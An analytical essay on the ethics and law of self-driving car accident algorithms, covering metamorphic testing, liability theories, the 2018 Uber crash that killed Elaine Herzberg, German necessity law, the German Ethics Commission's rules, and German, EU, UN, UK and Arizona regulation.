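Engineers normally test software by comparing its output with the correct one, which is difficult when people disagree about what is correct. Tang and colleagues use *metamorphic testing*, which checks how the output changes when the tester changes the input. If a tester replaces a man on a crossing with a woman and changes nothing else, the car should drive exactly the same way. The tester doesn't need to know what the car should have done in either scene. The tester doesn't need to read the code either, so the method also works on an end-to-end network.

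Tang and colleagues turn four principles into checks of this kind: a car should treat people equally whatever their personal traits, put humans before animals, keep casualties low, and favour pedestrians who obey traffic rules over those who don't. They tested the method on the driving system built into a commercial simulator, with the car going 100 km/h, too fast to stop. The car tended to hit the girl when a woman was ahead and a girl was in the lane to the left, and it hit the person when a person and a boar were on the crossing.

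These results are illustrations more than findings. Tang and colleagues don't say how many runs they did, and a simulator's built-in driver may have little in common with the software in a real taxi. The car may have hit the girl because of where she stood, not because she was a child. Swapping the positions of the girl and the woman would settle that, and the method was designed for this kind of comparison.

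The principles are also more contested than Tang and colleagues suggest. Keeping casualties low and favouring people who obey the rules conflict when a car must hit either five people crossing illegally or one crossing legally. A car that always brakes in a straight line, as Davnall recommends, would treat men and women alike but fail the other three checks whenever the person or group it was supposed to spare was in its lane. A regulator could run these checks on any car without seeing its code, but would first have to decide whether Davnall's car should pass.

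## Who answers for the rule, and what the law allows

A regulator that decided whether Davnall's car should pass would take responsibility for a rule before anyone got hurt. Courts usually decide afterwards who pays and whether anyone deserves punishment. These responsibilities can fall on different people. If a car in the truck case swerves and kills the pedestrian, a legislature may have required the swerve, a company's engineers may have programmed it, and an insurer may pay the man's family.

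Compensation is easier to settle than blame, which requires somebody to have done something wrong. A fund can pay a victim's family even if everyone agrees that the car did the right thing.

### Paying for harm without blaming the unlucky

The manufacturer is the obvious party to hold responsible for a crash, since it designs the system and ought to know its flaws. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) argue in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* that full liability might make the cars too financially risky to develop, while complete protection from liability would remove a reason to improve them. They want the state to limit liability enough to keep development going, but not to shield a company that knowingly sells a dangerous car because fixing it costs too much.

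Their main reason is that the cars could save lives. Lin had objected that if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 yearly road deaths in the United States, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would otherwise have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin agree that a liberal state may not trade some people's lives for others', but deny that this is such a trade, because the decision should be judged by each person's risk at the time it is made. Someone who flies from Egypt to South Africa because flying is safer than sailing has chosen well, even if the plane crashes. Similarly, a windscreen glued into its frame may occasionally delay a rescue, but it is still in the interest of everyone who rides behind one.

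This answer works only if no identifiable group ends up at greater risk, as they acknowledge. Self-driving cars in general may well meet that condition, since a car that rarely crashes is safer for everybody than a human driver. An accident algorithm is less likely to meet it, because choosing one rule over another usually raises somebody's risk, as it did for the oncoming driver when the car gave the cyclist more room. So the argument supports licensing the cars but doesn't establish which rule to license.

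Users could also be responsible, for instance through a duty to watch the road and step in. If automation reduced accidents by 15 per cent and watchful users reduced them by another 15, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would support the duty, although it would make the cars useless to blind people and to anyone who wanted to sleep on the way. But users must have a real chance of preventing the crash. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. A safer car might go 2 million kilometres without one, which is more than 130 years of driving at 15,000 kilometres a year. Few people can stay alert with nothing to do when accidents are that rare.

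Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin consider it a form of defamation to convict people of failing to prevent crashes they could not have prevented. The state would be declaring that someone's inattention had killed a person, when paying attention would have made no difference.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin also consider holding users responsible simply for taking the risk of using a car. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thinks luck can affect how much blame a driver deserves. In his view, a careless driver who kills a child deserves much more blame than an equally careless one who meets nobody, while a driver entirely without fault deserves none. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that nobody who uses a car is entirely without fault, because every trip knowingly puts others at some risk. Nagel's view would then make an unlucky user seriously guilty because of that tiny fault, which they find absurd. They would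 instead have all users share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based on mileage.

A shared fund is a sensible way to pay victims. If a million cars caused 100 serious crashes a year, each costing €1 million, every user would pay €100 a year and nobody would face ruin because their car crashed. But the fund gives a company little reason to program its cars carefully unless its own crash record affects what it pays. It also does not settle who should have chosen the rule.

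### Who took the blame for Elaine Herzberg's death

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. The car was travelling at 45 mph when it detected Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. It tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what its braking system was designed to handle. Uber had also designed the system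 not to brake in an emergency to soften an impact, and relied on Vasquez to do that. Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console until about a second before the crash, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

This crash posed no dilemma. A car at 45 mph covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds and, by the earlier braking formula, needs about 26 metres to stop on a dry road. The software could have waited more than four seconds before braking and still stopped the car in time. But Uber had decided in advance to leave emergency braking to the human when a crash was likely. That decision was also an accident algorithm, although it didn't rank people's lives.

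The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and doing too little about *automation complacency*, people's tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

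Uber settled with Herzberg's family within eleven days, on terms their lawyer did not disclose, as Vanian (2018) reported in *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*. The county attorney for Tempe had previously worked with Uber and handed the charging decision to a neighbouring county. That county's attorney, Sheila Polk, wrote back a year later that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but she gave no legal reasons in the letter (Polk, 2019).

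Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. According to Newsday (2023), the authorities said she had been streaming a television show on a phone, but her lawyers said the show was playing on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. Her lawyers also argued that Uber had made a crash inevitable by putting her in the car without a second employee.

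The company that chose the rule settled a civil claim and faced no charges, while the employee who was supposed to make up for the car's limitations was convicted of a crime. That difference doesn't make the conviction unfair. Under Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's test, it matters whether an attentive person could have prevented the crash, and the employee may well have been able to. Polk raised this question in a letter, writing that the collision video probably didn't show what a person in the driver's seat would have seen and recommending an expert analysis.

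But the test also counts against Uber, which should have expected some of its operators to look away. A driverless taxi has no operator in the driver's seat to share the blame, so after a similar crash, prosecutors would have to find fault with someone at the company or with no one.

### When necessity justifies and when it only excuses

If a company programs its car to swerve in the truck case and the pedestrian dies, the company's engineers might plead necessity. The same defence might protect a passenger who sets an ethical knob. German criminal law divides necessity into two defences, and this division has shaped much of the European debate.

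Section 34 of the German Criminal Code *justifies* an act when the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms, so a driver who smashes through somebody's fence to avoid a child acts lawfully. Section 35 only *excuses* people who act unlawfully to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them from a danger to life, limb or liberty. The act is still wrong, but the court doesn't punish it. The victim may lawfully resist an excused act but has to put up with a justified one.

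Most German lawyers hold that every human life has the same absolute value, so saving five people does not outweigh killing one. A human driver who swerved in the truck case to save herself would therefore act unlawfully, but section 35 could excuse her. On this view, neither section protects the programmer, who was never in danger. A prosecutor might treat the death as intentional, because under German law a person who foresees a possible death and accepts it acts with intent.

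Section 35 doesn't cover people who save strangers either. Kirchmair describes a case that the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel invented in 1951. A freight car breaks loose on a mountain track and races towards a crowded passenger train. A railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel thought the official was not culpable. Many German scholars would excuse him under an unwritten rule, though the courts have never clearly recognised one. In 1915 Josef Kohler asked whether to punish a motorist who can't stop and steers into one person instead of others, and he answered "certainly not".

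Kirchmair warns against using these cases as a basis for programming cars, because Welzel and Kohler were asking only whether to punish someone afterwards. We can forgive the railway official without wanting to install a switch that automatically does the same thing every time.

Some German criminal lawyers nevertheless think a programmer can have a full defence, because somebody may die whatever he tells the car to do, even if he tells it to stay in its lane, and the law can't demand the impossible. He also writes the rule before any particular person is on the pavement or in the car. If the rule lowers everyone's risk of dying, it resembles a law requiring seat belts, which do harm in about one accident in a hundred but save far more people.

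The first point is not very strong, because the programmer could have the car brake in its lane, as most opponents of the defence would want. Those opponents have a problem on a bend, though, where "straight ahead" might mean following the road or leaving it. The point about risk is stronger, but like the contractarian arguments for saving the greater number, it may not hold for people who nearly always walk.

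American law leaves more room for counting lives. The Model Penal Code, which many states have used as a template, justifies an otherwise criminal act if the person believes it necessary to avoid a greater harm than the one the law against it is meant to prevent. The Code does not exclude human lives from this comparison.

### Mercedes takes back its answer

Christoph von Hugo gave his advice to save "the one in the car" in an interview with *Car and Driver* at the 2016 Paris motor show. The magazine reported that all future Mercedes-Benz cars with high or full automation would put their occupants first. Morris (2016) quotes him giving another reason, that a car could sacrifice itself to save people outside, but "you don't know what happens to them after that".

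Within days, the company said that the magazine had misquoted him and left out some of his words. Its parent company, Daimler, said in a statement quoted in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians* that it had never decided in favour of occupants, and that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives. It added that German law did not permit a decision for one person and against another, and that other countries had similar laws. When Jalopnik asked *Car and Driver*, it had not yet heard of any mistake.

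Daimler withdrew one rule without replacing it. It promised to avoid dilemmas, to give all road users the highest possible level of safety, and to follow the law and whatever society found acceptable. In the truck case, no manoeuvre gives everyone the highest possible safety. If the law forbids any choice that favours one person over another, it is also hard to see what the car could lawfully do, since staying in its lane endangers the passengers and swerving endangers the pedestrian. Daimler presumably meant that the car must not compare people at all, but its customers still needed to know what the car would do.

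### The German Ethics Commission

Germany's transport minister had already appointed a commission to work on such questions. It first met in September 2016 under Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop, the president of the country's largest motoring club and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen.

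The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving published 20 rules in June 2017. Under Rule 5, designers should prevent dilemmas from arising, through defensive driving, better brakes and sensors, or limits on where the cars may go. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property, so a car must accept damage to either if that prevents injury to a person.

Rule 8 covers what the Commission calls genuine dilemmas, such as a choice between one life and another. In the Commission's view, nobody can standardise these decisions or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question. A human driver who killed one person to save several would act unlawfully but not necessarily culpably, and a court can judge that afterwards from the circumstances. The Commission didn't think a programmer could turn such judgements into general instructions. It recommended that an independent public agency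 study crashes and collect the lessons.

This is a fair description of the difficulty, but the car still needs an instruction, and Rule 9 goes some way towards giving one:

- A car may not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.
- It may not offset victims against one another.
- General programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
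- People involved in creating the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who aren't.

The second and third points seem to conflict, because a program that reduces the number of victims will sometimes hit one person instead of three. Kirchmair reports that the members could not agree on a consistent explanation. They accepted that if such a program lowered every road user's risk equally, it would also have been in the interest of the people it later killed. But they refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. They admitted disagreement but allowed that reducing the number of deaths might be permissible when several people are already in immediate danger.

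In the truck case, Rule 9 seems to require the car to stay in its lane, because the pedestrian on the pavement has nothing to do with the danger, while the passengers are at least taking part in traffic. In Kohler's case, the car can't stop and will hit somebody on any path, so the Commission's exception might allow it to steer towards the smaller group. This is close to Foot's view of the runaway tram. But the people to one side of Kohler's car are in danger only if it turns towards them, and whether the exception applies depends on whether we count them as already threatened.

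Like the philosophers' version of this distinction, this one leaves unclear whether a cyclist counts as "involved". If she does, the car may perhaps include her in a count of victims. Otherwise, it must not sacrifice her to save passengers, however many there are.

In Rule 10, the Commission expected that as cars take over the driving, accountability would shift from motorists to manufacturers, the companies operating the systems, and the public bodies that make decisions about infrastructure and law. Under Rule 12, the public is entitled to know how companies program the cars, and an independent expert body should review the guidance those companies follow. If Arizona had followed these two rules, then before Herzberg died an outside reviewer might have questioned Uber's decision to leave emergency braking to a person.

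### What the 2021 Act requires

Germany turned part of this into law in July 2021. As Kirchmair explains, the Act on Autonomous Driving requires every car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions. The system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If it can't avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must account for their importance and put human life first. If it can't avoid endangering human life, it must not weight people differently based on personal characteristics.

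A June 2022 decree added what is known as the "Mercedes rule", in response to von Hugo's remark. If a car can protect its occupants' lives only by endangering other people's, it must not put protecting the occupants above protecting the others. The decree doesn't forbid the opposite ranking, so a company could apparently program its cars to put pedestrians first.

The table applies the wording of the Act and the decree to rules that philosophers have proposed.

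| Accident algorithm | Under the Act and the decree |
|---|---|
| Put the passengers first | Forbidden |
| Spare the young before the old | Forbidden |
| Use age to estimate who would survive | Unclear |
| Minimise expected deaths | Neither required nor clearly forbidden |
| Never swerve into others | Not forbidden |
| Choose by lottery | Not mentioned |

It is unclear whether the law allows Leben's proposal, because his car uses age only to estimate how badly a collision would hurt someone. A court might treat that as a medical estimate or as a forbidden weighting. Even the maker of a car that protects its passengers could try to get around the decree by claiming, as von Hugo did, that the car acts on the more reliable estimate. A regulator would need to see the cost function to know whether the claim was true.

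The biggest gap is the lack of a rule on whether the number of victims should matter. The Act left out the Commission's ban on offsetting victims, and it doesn't require cars to save as many people as possible. In the truck case, a car that swerves because it counts all six people equally doesn't rank the pedestrian below any passenger, and a car that stays in its lane doesn't break the decree either. Under these provisions alone, two companies could sell cars in Germany that do opposite things in the same emergency.

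The choice isn't really free, however. Article 1 of Germany's constitution declares human dignity inviolable, and most German legal scholars take that to forbid trading some lives for others. A company that programmed the car to swerve would be relying on a gap in the Act and going against the prevailing view of the constitution, and criminal law could also apply. Its lawyers would probably advise keeping the car in its lane, so the gap may favour that rule in practice.

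### May the law count people?

The scholars who oppose counting lives rely heavily on a 2006 decision by Germany's Constitutional Court. It overturned a law that would have let the air force shoot down a passenger plane that terrorists were using as a weapon. The court held that shooting down the plane would treat the innocent people on board as mere objects in an operation to save others.

The business ethicist Christoph Lütge, a member of the Ethics Commission, was asked whether the commission contradicted this ruling by tolerating programming that reduces casualties. In TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, he answers that the people on the plane are identifiable, whereas nobody knows who the victims of a general program for cars will be. This can't be the whole difference, because the law that the court struck down was also a general rule, and parliament passed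 it without knowing who would be on such a plane.

Kirchmair has a better reason for treating the two cases differently. Shooting down a plane almost certainly kills everyone on board, whereas a car compares chances of collision and injury, and everyone who uses the roads is exposed to similar risks. He cites a European Court of Human Rights judgment on the siege of a Moscow theatre, where Russian forces used gas against terrorists holding an audience hostage. The court found that using the gas did not in itself violate the hostages' right to life, partly because they had a real chance of surviving it. But the gas was also meant to save the hostages, as he concedes, and a swerve onto the pavement does nothing for the pedestrian.

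He bases his position on the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also obliges states to take precautions against deadly dangers. In his view, the article neither forbids nor requires programming cars to save the larger group. A state that prohibits such programming lets more people die, a state that requires it is responsible for the deaths of the smaller group, and a state that does neither leaves the decision to companies. He thinks the duty to protect life may favour the larger group, but only a ruling by the European Court of Human Rights will settle the matter.

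His strongest point is that legislators can't avoid responsibility by not addressing the question. Some of his supporting arguments are weaker. He notes that the law already treats genocide as worse than murder and limits civilian deaths in war by weighing them against the military advantage. But a law can punish the killing of many people more severely without allowing anyone to kill one person to save them.

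Kirchmair also thinks that phrases such as "reduce harm" are too vague for software, and that lawmakers will have to put numbers in the law. A statute could, for instance, permit a car to swerve only if this lowers expected deaths and no bystander's risk of dying rises above 5 per cent. With the earlier figures for the truck case, the car would stay in its lane, because swerving gives the pedestrian an 80 per cent chance of dying. In Lawlor's version, where the pedestrian's risk is 1 per cent, it would swerve. Legislators might be reluctant to defend the 5 per cent limit, but voters could see it and argue for a different one.

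### Rules beyond Germany

The European Union adopted similar rules in August 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles before they go on sale. According to Kirchmair, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 forbids weighting people by personal characteristics when a risk to human life is unavoidable. It also forbids cars from ranking the lives of people outside below those of the people inside. It therefore rules out cars that favor their passengers across the EU, as the German decree does in Germany.

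The regulation also requires manufacturers to take road users' vulnerability into account, which presumably means that cars should be more careful around pedestrians and cyclists. But a child or someone in a wheelchair is vulnerable too, and a car that gave them extra protection in a dilemma might be weighing personal characteristics. The natural solution is to let the car slow down for a child long before any emergency but ignore her age if one occurs, though this isn't explicit in the quoted text.

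Like the German Act, the EU regulation leaves open whether a car should take into account how many people it could hit. It requires cars to minimise risks to their occupants and other road users, which could mean steering towards the smaller group or just ordinary caution. An expert group advising the European Commission had declined in 2020 to propose a solution for every dilemma, and recommended involving the public instead.

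UN Regulation No. 157, which the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It requires these systems to avoid a collision if they can do so safely without causing another. This requirement is close to Lawlor's rule against swerving into others, but it doesn't cover cases where every manoeuvre would cause a collision.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for overall safety but no rule for distributing harm. It requires the government to write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without these vehicles. A fleet could meet both aims whether it protected its passengers or minimised deaths. The Act is much more specific about who answers for a crash. When an authorised car is driving itself, the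 person in the driver's seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the company behind the system answers to the regulator. This immunity would not have covered Vasquez, because she was supervising a test car.

Kirchmair found no federal or state regulation of dilemma cases in the United States in 2023. Arizona, where Herzberg died, had passed a law on driverless vehicles in 2021. It requires companies to give the state a plan for how police should deal with the cars, and it requires the cars to obey traffic laws. If the driving system fails, the car must reduce the risk of a crash, for example by stopping. None of this applies when the system is working and every path will hurt someone. A company there could choose its own accident algorithm without telling anybody, and outsiders might not examine it until a case reached a jury.
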